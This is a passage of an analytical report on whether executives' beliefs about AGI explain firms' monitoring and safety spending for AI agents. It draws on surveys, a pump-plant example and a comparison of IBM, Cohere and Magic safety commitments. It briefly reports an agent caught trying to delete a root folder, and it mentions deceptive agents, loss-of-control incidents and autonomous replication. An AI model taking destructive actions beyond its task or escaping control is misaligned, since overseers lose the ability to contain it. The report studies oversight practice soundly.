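Some of the executives' other answers resemble those of people who believe in AGI and feel rushed. PwC reports that 88% expected to increase AI-related budgets in the next 12 months because of agents, more than a quarter of them by at least 26%, and that 46% worried their company was falling behind competitors. These budgets cover AI in general, so they don't show safety spending. The published results also don't compare the plans of executives who expect AGI with those of executives who don't.

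Yet only 20% of the executives trusted agents with financial transactions, though 38% trusted them with data analysis. If the 20% and the 71% who expected AGI within two years are both shares of all respondents, at least 51% expected AGI within two years but did not trust today's agents with money. Some executives who doubt AGI may trust agents with money, but PwC does not report how many gave that pair of answers.

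PwC's respondents most often named cybersecurity and cost as their main challenges (34% each), but PwC wrote that the top-ranked challenges "strike us mostly as safe excuses". It argued that companies can make agents secure, and that the harder problems are connecting agents across the business and getting employees to use them. PwC also called managing the risks of agents essential, but it told readers to "get off the bench" and promoted its own software for coordinating agents. It makes money when hesitant clients go ahead. A chief executive who agreed with PwC about excuses might treat a security engineer's objections as timidity, whether or not the executive had any opinion about AGI.

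A much larger survey makes it doubtful that most executives are planning for AGI. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. On average, they expected AI to raise their firms' productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. If 71% of them had expected AGI within two years and thought it would raise their firm's productivity by just 5%, and nobody had expected a fall, the average would have been at least 3.6%.

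PwC's respondents may have been more enthusiastic about AI. Or, like the economic sceptics described earlier, executives may sincerely expect AGI but think their own companies will take years to use it. They might instead agree with a bold statement about AGI in one survey and give a sober estimate in another because they never connect the two. In that case, neither belief nor doubt would much affect what they spend.

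Their experience of AI so far has also been modest. Yotzov and colleagues found that 69% of firms used AI, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. Executives who used AI themselves may not have learned much about how it fails, because average use was 1.5 hours a week.

### Leaders, sceptics and the people who build agents

Executives might view AI risk differently from technical staff, who see the systems' errors firsthand, because executives are accountable for results. In the December 2025 version of their podcast study, Koçak and colleagues tested whether a speaker's profession predicted the tone of 1,130 conclusions about AI's risks and effects. For a male speaker, their estimates imply that about 27% of an academic's conclusions would be pessimistic, compared with 20% for a technology executive and 21% for an industry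 researcher or practitioner.

The difference between executives and academics was only marginally significant, and that between technical staff and academics was not significant. Executives were also no more likely than academics to be optimistic. If they differed at all, they seem to have given more neutral opinions. The estimates for executives and technical staff are very close, so the study provides no evidence that executives discount AI risk more than technical staff do. It covers what well-known guests chose to say in public, on subjects that included jobs as well as catastrophe.

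Some sceptics may have no opinion about agents. For *Will Agents Replace Us?*, Balic (2025) surveyed 130 people, mainly through an event about AI and programming. A clustering program put 14 of them in a group whose most common view was that AI will never replace programmers because "creativity can't be automated". Their most common answer was "no opinion" when Balic asked what worried them most about agents, whether they would give up control for efficiency, and whether they trusted developers' claims.

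Neither argument about doubters accounts for this indifference. A chief engineer who has never thought about how agents fail has no estimate of p to put into the spending model and may accept whatever monitoring the vendor includes. But the group has only 14 people, and the program may have put them together because they skipped so many questions. The paper's text and table also contradict each other about the two larger groups, though they agree about this one.

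Balic also found that people who thought AI was already replacing programmers, or soon would, more often said that their organisations were using agents. Few surveys measure a belief together with a practice, although here the belief was about programming and the practice was adoption rather than safety. The finding fits the possibility that doubters have lower exposure and so need smaller safety budgets. The evidence is weak, however, because Balic's model, which used all the other answers to predict which organisations had deployed agents, did no better than chance could explain.

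Engineers who build agents have reasons to worry about them that are unrelated to AGI. For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers who had worked on reducing the risks of their own agents. The interviews covered the developers' concerns and how they responded to them, but not their beliefs about AGI. Nineteen raised inaccuracy, which they considered worse in agents because errors build up over many steps. Sixteen mentioned actions that nobody could explain or trace, and eight feared that agents would break the rules set for them. Security staff had caught one developer's agent "trying to find and delete root folder", which could have wiped the machine it ran on.

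The developers paid less attention to harms further from their products, such as lost jobs. They usually gave a risk higher priority when it threatened the product, such as through poor performance, failures after release, lost users or a breach of regulations. Similarly, Field's industry respondents cared about safety work but discounted catastrophe.

Developers' beliefs about what the agents could currently do also affected their priorities. Fourteen said they judged a risk partly by how robust they thought the system was. One had stopped worrying much about agents inventing tool calls because larger models no longer seemed to do it. That developer may have been right, but confidence in present models can lower a risk's priority regardless of what someone believes about AGI. Cost mattered too. Twenty-two developers said that safety measures made engineering more expensive, and nine mentioned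 time pressure.

The word "tool" came up again when one developer interviewed called the agent "just a tool for the office worker" and suggested that the office worker was to blame if it worked badly. Another developer thought it would be wrong to fire an employee for an agent's mistake. If the pump plant took the first developer's view, it would hold the night-shift planner responsible for the schedule and might see little need to do its own monitoring.

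IBM's developers are not typical of industry. IBM sells AI products and has an internal ethics board, and the researchers chose people who had already dealt with agent risks. Factory engineers, who buy agents rather than build them, may see fewer of the failures that made these developers careful.

### Answers that may be out of date

The answers about AGI above all date from 2025 or earlier, and AI has advanced a great deal since. In a 2025 survey cited by Sarma and colleagues, a quarter of experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040, while another quarter gave it a 30% chance. The publication Understanding AI reported that in November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a computer-checked proof of one of these problems, the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude.

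Mathematics is part of the STEM research in Field's definition of AGI, so some of Field's respondents would probably answer differently today. The industry group's doubt that existing methods can produce AGI may have held up least well. Fewer respondents may also agree with the statement about the off switch after the loss-of-control incidents of 2026.

People can change their minds about AGI without changing their opinion of a scheduling agent. The pump plant's chief engineer would learn almost nothing from the proof about how often an agent misreads a stock record. The engineer might even trust the agents more, assuming that software able to prove the Riemann hypothesis can also plan a week of pump production. In that case, the engineer would have stopped doubting AGI and lowered the estimate of p, which is the opposite of what the neglect argument predicts.

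Some doubters may not change their minds. Sarma and colleagues describe a pattern, based on limited data, in which forecasters place AGI about 15 to 25 years away no matter when they make the forecast. An engineer who said "decades away" in 2025 could say the same in 2030, even though the predicted date would have moved later.

More than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favour slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, according to *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026). The result cannot show how far opinion has moved since Field's survey, because that survey worded the question differently and surveyed different people. The new result is also about what frontier labs should do, and a researcher can want them to slow down while using an agent at work every day.

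Marketplace's *America's CEOs are spending big on AI, new KPMG survey finds* (2026) reports that nearly four in five chief executives consider AI spending a top investment priority for the next three years. EY (2026) also found in its December survey that US leaders were willing to accept higher overheads and slower rollouts to protect their data and govern autonomous systems. This is a stated willingness to make safety investments as defined here, and it differs sharply from the "safe excuses" of 2025. However, EY sells advice on AI governance, and executives may promise a slower rollout more readily than they approve one.

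The people who answer such surveys may not control the money either. The headline of EconoTimes' *IBM Survey Finds Few AI Executives Control Investment Decisions* suggests that the executives who lead AI often don't control its funding. IBM and Oxford Economics surveyed 1,667 senior executives responsible for some aspect of AI between April and June 2026. Forty-eight percent said that agents act across workflows in their organisations, and 75% reported that governance, risk or compliance had delayed action based on AI. Some of those delays may be useful safety checks and others mere paperwork. A survey that recorded only AI leaders' opinions of AGI could miss the beliefs of the compliance officers who caused the delays and the finance directors who set the budgets.

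## How much firms monitor their agents and whether belief explains the gaps

If doubt about AGI leads firms to neglect safety, the neglect should show in how they control their agents. Consultancies, technology companies and universities repeatedly surveyed firms about those controls in 2025 and 2026. The surveys measure self-reported practice, but hardly any also recorded what respondents believed about AGI.

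### How builders supervise agents that work

Pan and colleagues collected the most technical detail. Besides the ten-step limit described earlier, they report that 47% of the agents take fewer than five steps before a person intervenes. At the pump plant, an agent limited to fewer than five steps could read a rush order, check the stock, find a free slot and propose a move before having to wait for a planner.

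Sixty builders answered that question, but only 31 described how they evaluate their agents. Of those 31, who could name several methods, 74% have people check the output, 52% have a second language model grade it, and 42% test it with fixed rules. With so few answers, each share could easily be off by 15 points or more.

Most of this checking concerns the quality of the answer. The 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed put correctness ahead of security and relied on the system's design to limit what the agent could do. Some agents could read live systems but not change them. Others worked in a sealed test environment until their changes had passed fixed checks. In 16 of the 20 cases, people had set the sequence of tasks in advance. Of the surveyed builders, 38% named technical performance, which includes reliability, as their top priority in development, while 17% named compliance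 and 3% named governance.

All these agents had already succeeded well enough to reach real users. Pan and colleagues started their interviews with teams they knew at large technology companies, then recruited more widely as findings came in. The interviews covered 14 agents in full use and six in pilots. The survey received 306 responses, but the main results are based on the 86 about systems in production or pilot use.

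The study describes how people supervise working agents, but it can't show that the supervision is why they work. Its 86 agents would not include one that a plant let run for 50 steps unsupervised and then removed because it performed badly. Some of the abandoned agents may have had five-step limits too. The study also has little to do with factories, since the most common fields were technology (48%), finance and banking (44%) and corporate services (42%), and an agent could belong to more than one.

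### From a written policy to a working control

Nearly every large company now has an AI policy, but far fewer can enforce it. In September 2026, EY (2026) published a survey of 202 senior AI executives at publicly traded US companies with annual revenue of at least $1 billion, and concluded that controls were not keeping pace with the use of autonomous systems. In *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey*, Neely (2026) reports that 98% of respondents said their company had a formal AI governance policy, but 26% said their company could not detect unauthorised agents in its own systems.

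At the pump plant, an unauthorised agent might be one that a buyer connected to the purchasing system through a personal account. The share of companies that would miss it may well be higher than 26%, because some companies that think they can detect such agents have never tried.

EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026) reports that 91% of the 202 companies used agents. Of those companies, 49% had not tailored their governance to agents, and 85% had some systems that worked without real-time human involvement.

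The same article covers a larger survey of 1,754 senior business and government leaders by EY and the research firm Oxford Economics. Only 6% of the leaders, or about 105 people, said their organisation had what EY calls an "agentic chain of control", meaning monitoring, detection and recovery that cover most or all of its agents. EY's own announcement, *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026), put the commercial benefit in the headline.

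IBM commissioned the largest of the three surveys. The research company Censuswide questioned 3,221 executives in September 2026 at organisations with at least 1,000 employees in six European countries, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Nordqvist (2026) reports in *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds* that 37% said their governance was designed to scale with the use of agents. 최 (2026) adds in a Korean news article on the same survey, *AI 사고는 이사회까지 갔는데⋯거버넌스 바꾼 기업은 40%*, that 98% had formally assigned responsibility for AI risk at board level. But the executives disagreed about who should answer for harm caused by an agent, and the most common choice, the chief information or technology officer, got 17%.

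In a survey by Grant Thornton, an accounting and consulting firm, only one in five organisations had tested a response plan for AI failures, although nearly three in four were piloting, scaling or running autonomous AI. In a Deloitte survey cited by CIO Dive, one in five companies had a mature model for governing autonomous agents.

| What respondents reported | Share | Survey | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
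| A formal AI governance policy | 98% | EY, 202 US companies | Neely |
| Board-level responsibility for AI risk | 98% | IBM, 3,221 executives | 최 |
| Ability to halt an agent or revoke its access at once | 65% | EY and Oxford Economics, 1,754 leaders | EconoTimes |
| Real-time oversight of most or all agents | 52% | EY and Oxford Economics, 1,754 leaders | EconoTimes |
| Governance designed to scale with agents | 37% | IBM, 3,221 executives | Nordqvist |
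| A tested response plan for AI failures | about 20% | Grant Thornton | Grant Thornton |
| A mature model for governing autonomous agents | about 20% | Deloitte | CIO Dive |
| Monitoring, detection and recovery for most or all agents | 6% | EY and Oxford Economics, 1,754 leaders | EconoTimes |

The samples differ, so the rows are only roughly in order. Still, almost everyone reports the measures that need only a document or an appointment, and far fewer report those that involve building, testing or monitoring something.

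Only about four of the 202 US companies lacked a policy, so a comparison of doubters with believers would show almost no difference on this measure. If belief matters, it must affect the measures lower in the table, which take time and staff.

Companies outside the 6% that meet EY's standard may still monitor their agents. A company with live monitoring and an off switch for every agent would miss the standard if it could restore only some of its systems after a failure. Grant Thornton reports that 95% of organisations don't permit agents to make fully autonomous, high-stakes decisions, whereas 41% of the leaders in EY's larger survey said agents could make or approve material business decisions. Both figures could be right, because a $40,000 steel order might be material without being high-stakes.

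Many respondents admit that their controls fall short. Pogorelec (2026), in *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, reports that, of 3,600 decision-makers surveyed, over half said their AI could act on its own and 87% pointed to a gap in approval and control. In a June study by IBM (2026), two-thirds of chief information and technology officers said they were accountable for AI systems they did not fully control. These admissions don't establish underinvestment, because even a firm that spends the right amount accepts some losses, and its managers could truthfully say that the controls need to work better.

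EY, IBM, Grant Thornton and Deloitte all sell advice or products for AI governance, so they benefit from reporting a large gap. Respondents may have the opposite motive, since few executives like to admit that nobody is monitoring the agents. No auditor checked the answers. Neither EconoTimes nor Nordqvist gives separate results for manufacturers, which makes the findings harder to apply to the pump plant.

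### What deadlines and incidents do to controls

The firms' answers suggest some causes of weak control that are unrelated to forecasts of AGI, including deployment deadlines. According to Neely, 47% of respondents in the survey of 202 companies acknowledged that someone had bypassed governance at some point to meet a deployment deadline. Gonzalez (2026), in *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance*, describes the same group as knowing that their organisation bypassed governance processes to deploy AI faster. Respondents could have said yes whether staff skipped one form two years ago or bypass governance every month, and could have said no because they hadn't heard about a bypass.

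IBM's survey produced a comparable result without asking anyone to admit a failing. 최 reports that if AI adoption ran ahead of governance, 56% of the executives would continue within set risk limits and 33% would wait until the governance was ready. Continuing within limits can be sensible. For example, the pump plant might let its agents keep moving jobs within the week while engineers finish the alarm system. But the limits might not hold when a large order is late.

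If believers in AGI set tighter deadlines, belief would explain some of the bypassing. But a trade fair or a customer's delivery date can also lead to tight deadlines.

Incidents might push firms the other way. IBM's *Eight in Ten EMEA Enterprises Escalate AI Incidents to Board or C-Suite* (2026) reports that 80% of surveyed executives said an AI-related incident had reached their board or senior leadership in the past year. Of those organisations, 40% changed their AI governance policy or framework in response, or 32% of the whole sample.

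Many of the incidents did not involve agents. *AI agents are testing corporate governance* (Gibson, 2026) lists data exposure, wrong decisions by AI and security breaches alongside agent failures. Only 35% of the organisations ran agents in production, so at least 45% of the executives must have been at organisations where an incident reached the leaders but no agents were in production.

The 40% figure also has no comparison group. Companies rewrite AI policies for many reasons, including new laws and new products. If 40% of the organisations with no such incident also changed their policies that year, the incidents made no difference. Nordqvist adds that a company with an unchanged policy may still have fixed the software or retrained its staff. A board can learn of an incident only if someone notices it, so firms with good monitoring may report more incidents than firms with none.

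In the survey by EY and Oxford Economics, 99% of organisations reported at least one agent problem or near miss in the past year that required intervention or remediation. Having had a problem therefore can't explain why some have better controls than others, but severity, which EY did not assess, might. In the survey of 202 companies, 36% had suffered an AI incident with material negative effects. It would be useful to know whether those companies were the ones that could detect unauthorised agents.

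Firms can also learn before anything goes wrong. In that survey, 92% of companies that put deployments through a formal assurance review found problems, and Neely reports that the reviews changed deployment decisions. The companies may have sent only their most doubtful projects for review. Even so, a review that finds a problem gives a sceptical engineer reason to raise their estimate of how often agents fail, and it costs far less than a burst casing.

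### A sudden fall in trust

Firms seem to have become more cautious about AI agents within a month, according to one survey. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports on a survey by the technology publication VentureBeat of its readers and panel members. "Production" here means live software that customers and staff use, not manufacturing. In July 2026, 75% of organisations with autonomous agents either already let them make certain changes to live systems with automated tests but no human review, or were building systems to allow this within a year. In August, the share was 56%. The share expecting to keep human review for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

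The July and August respondents were different people, and they had chosen to take part. August had 140 respondents, about 118 of whom worked at organisations with autonomous agents. The one difference between the samples that Plumb considers is that people with the final say on AI purchases made up 44% of respondents in July and 53% in August. This can't explain the fall, because final buyers were more willing than the rest to skip human review in both months, so a larger share of them should have raised the August figure. Among final buyers alone, the share willing to skip review fell from 88% to 61%.

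The share of respondents using OpenAI's own evaluation tools also rose from 31% to 59% in the same month. Companies seldom adopt software that fast, so the August respondents probably came from a different mix of companies, which may explain some of the fall in trust.

If part of the fall is real, its cause is unknown. The fall came before Anthropic's chief executive called for slower development of frontier AI in September, so that call cannot explain it. One possible cause is bad experience with AI. Of the respondents whose organisations test AI before release, 61% had seen an agent or language-model feature pass the tests and then fail in front of customers within the past year. Anyone who has seen this happen has good reason to keep a person in the process, whatever they think about AGI.

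Spending plans changed less. Asked which reliability investment would grow most over the next year, 30% of respondents chose human review in August, compared with 31% in July. The share choosing safety and policy evaluation, which includes testing whether an agent refuses when it should, fell from 16% to 11%. These answers show where respondents expected the most growth, not how much anyone spends.

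### Ackerman's study of perceptions

Ackerman (2025), in *Perceptions of Agentic AI in Organizations*, came close to asking whether belief affects practice. He set out to learn how organisations' perceptions of agentic AI influence their responsible AI practices, and how organisations calculate the return on those practices. "Responsible AI" is a broad term that covers ethical guidelines, transparency, safety standards and similar measures.

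Ackerman recruited 44 professionals through LinkedIn and professional networks. They worked with North American organisations that had at least 5,000 employees or $1 billion in revenue, and about 60% were in the technology industry. They filled in a short, anonymous online form. Ackerman sorted their answers into themes, with some help from AI tools, and counted how often each theme appeared together with each kind of responsible AI measure.

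Control was the main concern. Comments on autonomy and control appeared alongside transparency measures 22 times, accountability 20 times, and safety and security standards 15 times, but alongside consulting the people affected only twice. Respondents mentioned kill switches, fail-safes and keeping humans in control. Many organisations were unclear about how agents differ from other generative AI, and one respondent complained that vendors applied the label to "things that aren't agents".

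These counts show which subjects people mention together. A respondent who wants a kill switch may work for a company that has none. To measure an effect of perception on practice, Ackerman would have needed to score both and compare organisations that see agents differently. The perception scores would also need a source other than the answers that describe the practices, since someone enthusiastic about controls may both fear agents more and describe the company's precautions more generously.

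Ackerman chose the method for depth and acknowledges that the results can't be generalised statistically. Some respondents may have repeated their employer's policy rather than their own view. The study covered perceptions of agents, so even a perfect version of it would not measure doubt about AGI. Ackerman's guess that risk-averse organisations may favour more control, while those that want to be first push for autonomy, is worth testing.

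### Why nobody can split the figures by belief

EY's *autonomous AI adoption surges at tech companies as oversight falls behind* (2026) came closer to recording belief and practice in the same people. For this report, Atomik Research surveyed 500 business leaders at US technology companies with at least 5,000 employees in January and February 2026. EY defined "autonomous AI" as highly independent systems able to perform "any intellectual task at or above human capability" across many domains, which most researchers would call AGI. Of the leaders surveyed, 97% called pursuing it a high or essential priority for their long-term strategy.

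The same leaders reported that 52% of AI projects within departments ran without formal approval or oversight. Eighty-five percent said their organisation put speed to market ahead of exhaustive vetting before launch. At least 82% must therefore have both pursued something like AGI and favoured speed. Half said their AI governance or ethics leaders could halt a high-priority project on their own authority.

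This resembles the haste that previous sections discussed as a possible risk among believers. But leaders can pursue a technology without expecting it soon. Only about 15 of the 500 leaders did not treat autonomous AI as a high priority, so comparing them with the rest could reliably detect a difference in preference for speed only if it were about 26 percentage points or more. These were also technology companies, where one would expect more haste and more interest in AGI than at an industrial firm such as a pump maker.

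Elsewhere, the data on belief and practice come from different people. PwC's survey, in which 71% of executives expected AGI within two years, did not include the companies that admitted bypassing governance. Even if it had, the two totals would not show whether believers' firms were more likely to bypass governance than doubters' firms. If 71% of executives at one set of firms expected AGI soon and 47% of the same firms had bypassed governance, the firms that did so could include all of the doubters' firms and a quarter of the believers', or none of the doubters' and two-thirds of the believers'.

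Comparing sectors is no more reliable. Suppose that 80% of manufacturers and 40% of banks doubt AGI, while 50% of manufacturers and 90% of banks monitor their agents closely. The sector with more doubters then has fewer firms that monitor closely. But banking regulation could explain the whole gap in monitoring, and within each sector the doubters might monitor more than other firms do. Concluding from the sector averages that doubters monitor less would be an ecological fallacy, the mistake of inferring how individual members of a group behave from the group's average.

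An analyst with each respondent's answers could avoid these errors if the survey included a question about AGI. EY's *AI adoption outpaces governance as risk awareness among the C-suite remains low* (2025) reports a survey of executives that covered both their concerns about AI and their companies' controls. It found that about a third of companies had responsible controls for their current AI models, and that chief executives were more concerned about AI risks than other senior leaders were. A firm's recorded belief may therefore depend on which executive responds, and the executive with the strongest opinion may not be the one who buys the monitoring software.

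### Other differences between believers and doubters

If researchers surveyed the same firms about belief and practice and found that those that expect AGI sooner monitor their agents more, company size alone could produce that result. Large companies can afford a monitoring team, and their executives may hear more from AI vendors and so come to expect AGI sooner. The figures below are invented and describe 200 manufacturers whose beliefs have no effect on monitoring.

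| Firms | Believers | Believers that monitor closely | Doubters | Doubters that monitor closely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 70 | 56 (80%) | 30 | 24 (80%) |
| Small | 30 | 9 (30%) | 70 | 21 (30%) |
| All | 100 | 65 (65%) | 100 | 45 (45%) |

Large firms that believe in AGI monitor their agents as much as large firms that doubt it, and the same is true among small firms. Across all firms, monitoring is 20 percentage points higher among believers, but only because believers are more likely to be large. Someone who saw only the correlation between belief and monitoring, which is about 0.2, could wrongly conclude that doubting AGI makes manufacturers careless.

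Sector can similarly make belief appear to affect monitoring. Software companies have engineers who can build a logging system in a week, and they also employ many people who expect AGI. Regulation can also create an apparent effect, or hide a real one, because where the law sets how much firms must monitor, those that expect AGI and those that doubt it will monitor about the same amount.

In the survey by EY and Oxford Economics, 54% of organisations with full control coverage would let agents handle financial transactions without prior human approval, against 33% of the rest. A firm with few controls may therefore have less exposure, because it runs few agents or gives them little authority. The right budget in the spending model depends on exposure, so researchers testing for underinvestment should compare firms with similar numbers of agents and similar permissions.

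Adjusting for exposure would give the wrong answer if the question is how belief affects total spending on safety. If doubters run fewer agents because of their doubt, belief has affected their total spending, and a comparison at equal exposure removes that effect. A researcher would have to decide in advance whether to study how much doubters spend or whether they spend too little.

### Practice can change belief

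Monitoring may shape beliefs about AI. An engineer who reads agent logs every morning sees agents misread part numbers and report stock that doesn't exist, and may conclude that AGI is a long way off. Doubt about AGI would then go along with careful monitoring because the monitoring led to the doubt. Excellent controls could also lead a firm to the opposite view. Because it can catch its agents' mistakes, it gives them harder work, sees them succeed, and begins to think AGI is near.

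It is also hard to tell from studies of AI governance and profit whether one causes the other. EY (2025) surveyed 975 senior executives in 21 countries in August and September 2025 and found that those with real-time monitoring were 34% more likely to report improved revenue growth and 65% more likely to report improved cost savings. Monitoring might prevent expensive mistakes, but growing companies also have more money for monitoring, and well-run companies may be good at both monitoring and making money. EconoTimes makes the same reservation about the 2026 survey, in which 64% of organisations with full control coverage named time or cost savings on tasks as a leading benefit, compared with 39% of the others.

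Weak monitoring can make a firm's record look better than it is. Among organisations in that survey that had seen an agent take an incorrect action, 77% of those with full coverage said they had stopped every such action from taking effect, compared with 62% of the rest. But a firm that hardly monitors its agents knows of few incorrect actions, so it can sincerely report that it caught them all. The real gap could therefore be wider than 15 points.

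A serious incident could change a firm's beliefs and its practices together. If an agent at a pump plant cancelled a month of maintenance stops, the chief engineer might install alarms and also find predictions of AGI less convincing. In a survey the following spring, the plant would appear both doubtful about AGI and careful with its agents. To work out what came first, researchers would need to survey the same firms at least twice, and preferably record when each firm changed its controls.

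### How many firms a study would need

The size of a study depends on how strong a link it is meant to find. A correlation of 0.2 between belief and monitoring would be modest, with belief accounting for 4% of the variation in monitoring between firms. The usual formula for the number of firms, n, needed to detect a correlation r is

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) / C)² + 3, where C = ½·ln((1 + r)/(1 − r))

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so if no correlation existed, only one study in 20 would find one by chance. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, which is the chance of finding the correlation if it exists. C is r rescaled so that the size of its chance error depends only on the number of firms.

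For r = 0.2, C is 0.203. Dividing 2.80 by 0.203 gives about 13.8, whose square is about 191, and adding 3 gives 194 firms.

The formula also gives the weakest correlation that a survey of a given size would reliably detect. Field's survey had about 18 respondents from industry, so C is 2.80/√15, or 0.72, and r is about 0.62. Few opinions predict behaviour that closely. If only 14 of them answered the relevant questions, r rises to 0.69.

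| Survey | Respondents | Smallest correlation it could reliably detect |
|---|---|---|
| Field, industry respondents | 18 | 0.62 |
| Ackerman | 44 | 0.41 |
| VentureBeat, August (Plumb) | 140 | 0.23 |
| EY, large US companies (Neely) | 202 | 0.20 |
| EY and Oxford Economics (EconoTimes) | 1,754 | 0.07 |
| IBM and Censuswide (Nordqvist) | 3,221 | 0.05 |

The commercial surveys are therefore large enough to detect a link with beliefs about AGI. EY polled 202 companies and could have detected a correlation of 0.2 by adding one question about when, if ever, the respondent expects AGI, as long as the answers varied more than the technology leaders' did.

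In practice 194 firms would be too few, because questionnaires measure both AGI beliefs and monitoring unreliably. Suppose managers answer questions on both topics twice, a month apart, and their two answers on each topic correlate at only 0.6. A true correlation of 0.2 between belief and monitoring would then appear as 0.12, and detecting it would take about 540 firms. The earlier illustration based on French chief executives gave an effect of about 0.07, which would take about 1,600 firms to detect.

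These totals count only respondents from the group the question is about. If manufacturers make up 15% of a general business survey, it needs about 1,300 respondents to include 194 of them. The questionnaire also has to record each firm's size, sector, legal duties and number of agents, because adding respondents would not remove the effect of company size. A survey of 3,000 firms would still show the misleading correlation in the invented example almost every time.

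## What doubting and believing companies commit to in their governance documents

Some technology companies have published both their views on AGI and their promises about AI safety, so we can compare belief and commitment within one company. Belief here means a view stated publicly by a leader or in a document. Commitment means a promise, and the surveys of agent controls suggest that practice often lags behind written policy. Unlike a pump maker, these companies sell AI, but a pump maker may be their customer and depend on their promises.

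### What three companies have said about AGI

IBM sells software and consulting to other businesses and builds a family of language models called Granite. Its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, has doubted for some time that AGI is near. In a February 2025 commentary for Fortune, *IBM CEO* (Krishna, 2025), he wrote that he did not agree AGI was "around the corner". *IBM's CEO Says GenAI Is Great For Enterprise* (Morgan, 2025) reports that in December he put the chance of current AI technologies leading to AGI at 0 to 1%.

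Krishna's estimate applies only to today's methods. According to eeNews Europe, he expects any path to AGI to combine language models with something else. He also thinks present AI will unlock trillions of dollars of productivity in business. If the neglect argument is right, this combination of views should cause the most trouble, because someone who holds them would run many AI agents and see no reason to fear them.

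Cohere, a Canadian company, trains language models for businesses and governments. When it published its safety framework in February 2025, Cohere (2025) said it was "not focused on speculative risks". In a 2026 interview reported in The Star's *Canada's Cohere embraces 'low drama' amid AI giant tumult*, Cohere's chief AI officer, Joelle Pineau, dismissed theorising about AGI as a distraction. She said the company prefers the slogan "ROI over AGI", where ROI means return on investment.

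Neither remark is a forecast. A company could expect AGI in five years and still see no point in discussing it with a bank. Cohere counts as a doubter here because it treats AGI as hypothetical, but the evidence for its doubt is weaker than for IBM's.

Magic, a start-up that builds AI to write software, is a clear believer. According to Sequoia Capital's *Founder Eric Steinberger on Magic's Counterintuitive Approach to Pursuing AGI*, Steinberger started the company in 2022 after realising that AGI was closer than he had thought. *Magic*, a page by CapitalG, one of the company's investors, describes the company's purpose as building and safely deploying "aligned, superhuman AGI". Magic calls its safety policy the "AGI Readiness Policy".

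### Six commitments compared

For *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, checked the policies of 12 AI developers for nine elements, such as conditions for halting development, and quoted the relevant passages. The comparison covers Cohere and Magic but not IBM. In a footnote to an earlier version, METR (2025) mentioned IBM and the manufacturer Samsung as companies that had published similar documents.

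Outside pressure helps explain why the doubting companies published safety documents at all. In the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), 16 organisations, including IBM and Cohere, promised to publish a safety framework. IBM published its response on 7 February 2025 and Cohere followed four days later, and both referred to the Seoul commitments. A promise to governments can therefore lead a company to publish a safety document whatever its leaders think of AGI, although they still decide most of the content.

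METR's nine elements suit companies that train models. A company that runs agents needs other commitments, so the table below applies the same method to six that would matter at the pump plant. The IBM column draws on *AI agents* (2025), a paper by IBM's AI Ethics Board that includes practices IBM's consultants use with clients. The Magic column follows METR, whose nine elements do not list agents' permissions, live monitoring or incident reporting separately.

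| Commitment | IBM (doubter) | Cohere (doubter) | Magic (believer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Test each tool and agent alone, then together | Final evaluation, outside penetration test, no significant decline from the previous model | Develop tests for four dangerous capabilities before deploying frontier coding models |
| Limits on agents' authority | Only the tools a task needs, with the user's own permissions | Lists "excessive agency" as a risk but sets no rule on permissions | Not a separate METR element |
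| Live monitoring | Trace actions and detect endless loops | Watches for misuse where it can see usage; otherwise the customer's responsibility | Not a separate METR element |
| Shutdown | No plan | Cuts off accounts that abuse its models | Conditions for halting development, but none for halting deployment |
| Incident reporting | No commitment | Invites outsiders to report security flaws; no commitment to report incidents | Not a separate METR element |
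| Planning for loss of control | Describes misaligned and deceptive agents; no plan | Sets aside thresholds for autonomy and self-replication | Treats autonomous replication as a threat requiring strong safeguards |

Both doubters commit to testing and security in some detail, as IBM also does to agents' permissions and monitoring. Both commit to much less about what they would do after an agent goes seriously wrong. Magic has a threshold for one form of loss of control, but METR's comparison doesn't provide enough information to tell whether Magic monitors agents better or worse than IBM does.

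### What the companies test for

All three companies promise tests, but for different dangers. IBM's consultants check whether an agent picks the right tool and passes it the right values. At the pump plant, they would confirm that the agent sends the test stand the correct pressure for the casing being tested. Magic's tests cover capabilities that would be dangerous in the wrong hands or outside human control. One of its illustrative thresholds is a model that makes it at least ten times cheaper for an expert attacker to break critical infrastructure. Tests of this kind might not catch a scheduling agent that cancels a maintenance stop.

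Cohere tests its models for harmful output and weak security. Its framework has an unusually clear release rule. The company considers a model safe to launch when tests show "no significant regressions" from earlier versions, and its chief scientist makes the final decision. Before major releases, independent testers try to break into the software containers that hold the models.

The rule compares each new model with the previous one and sets no absolute limit, so safety can decline gradually without breaking it. If a model gives harmful answers to 20 of 1,000 test prompts and its successor to 28, the new model passes because chance could easily produce an increase of eight. If each of the next four versions adds another eight, the total reaches 60, three times the original number, and every release has still passed. Comparing the newest model with the oldest would reveal the decline. Cohere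 says it tracks the results of its red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) over time, which would help if someone compares results from far enough back.

The rule also does not account for what customers do with a better model. If the pump plant's new agent makes mistakes as often as the old one but is now allowed to stop a production line, the plant's expected loss has risen even though the model has not gotten worse.

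A bad test result can delay a launch at Cohere, but METR does not count this as a condition for halting deployment. METR counts only promises to stop deployment if a model shows capabilities of concern before safeguards are ready.

### Permissions, monitoring and who has to do it

IBM's advice on permissions is close to what an engineer at the pump plant would need. Each agent gets a narrow job and only the tools for that job, and it always acts with the permissions of the person using it. If a planner can't edit inspection records, neither can the planner's agent. This safeguard depends on people's existing permissions being set correctly. Someone must also decide whose permissions apply when an agent runs overnight with no user.

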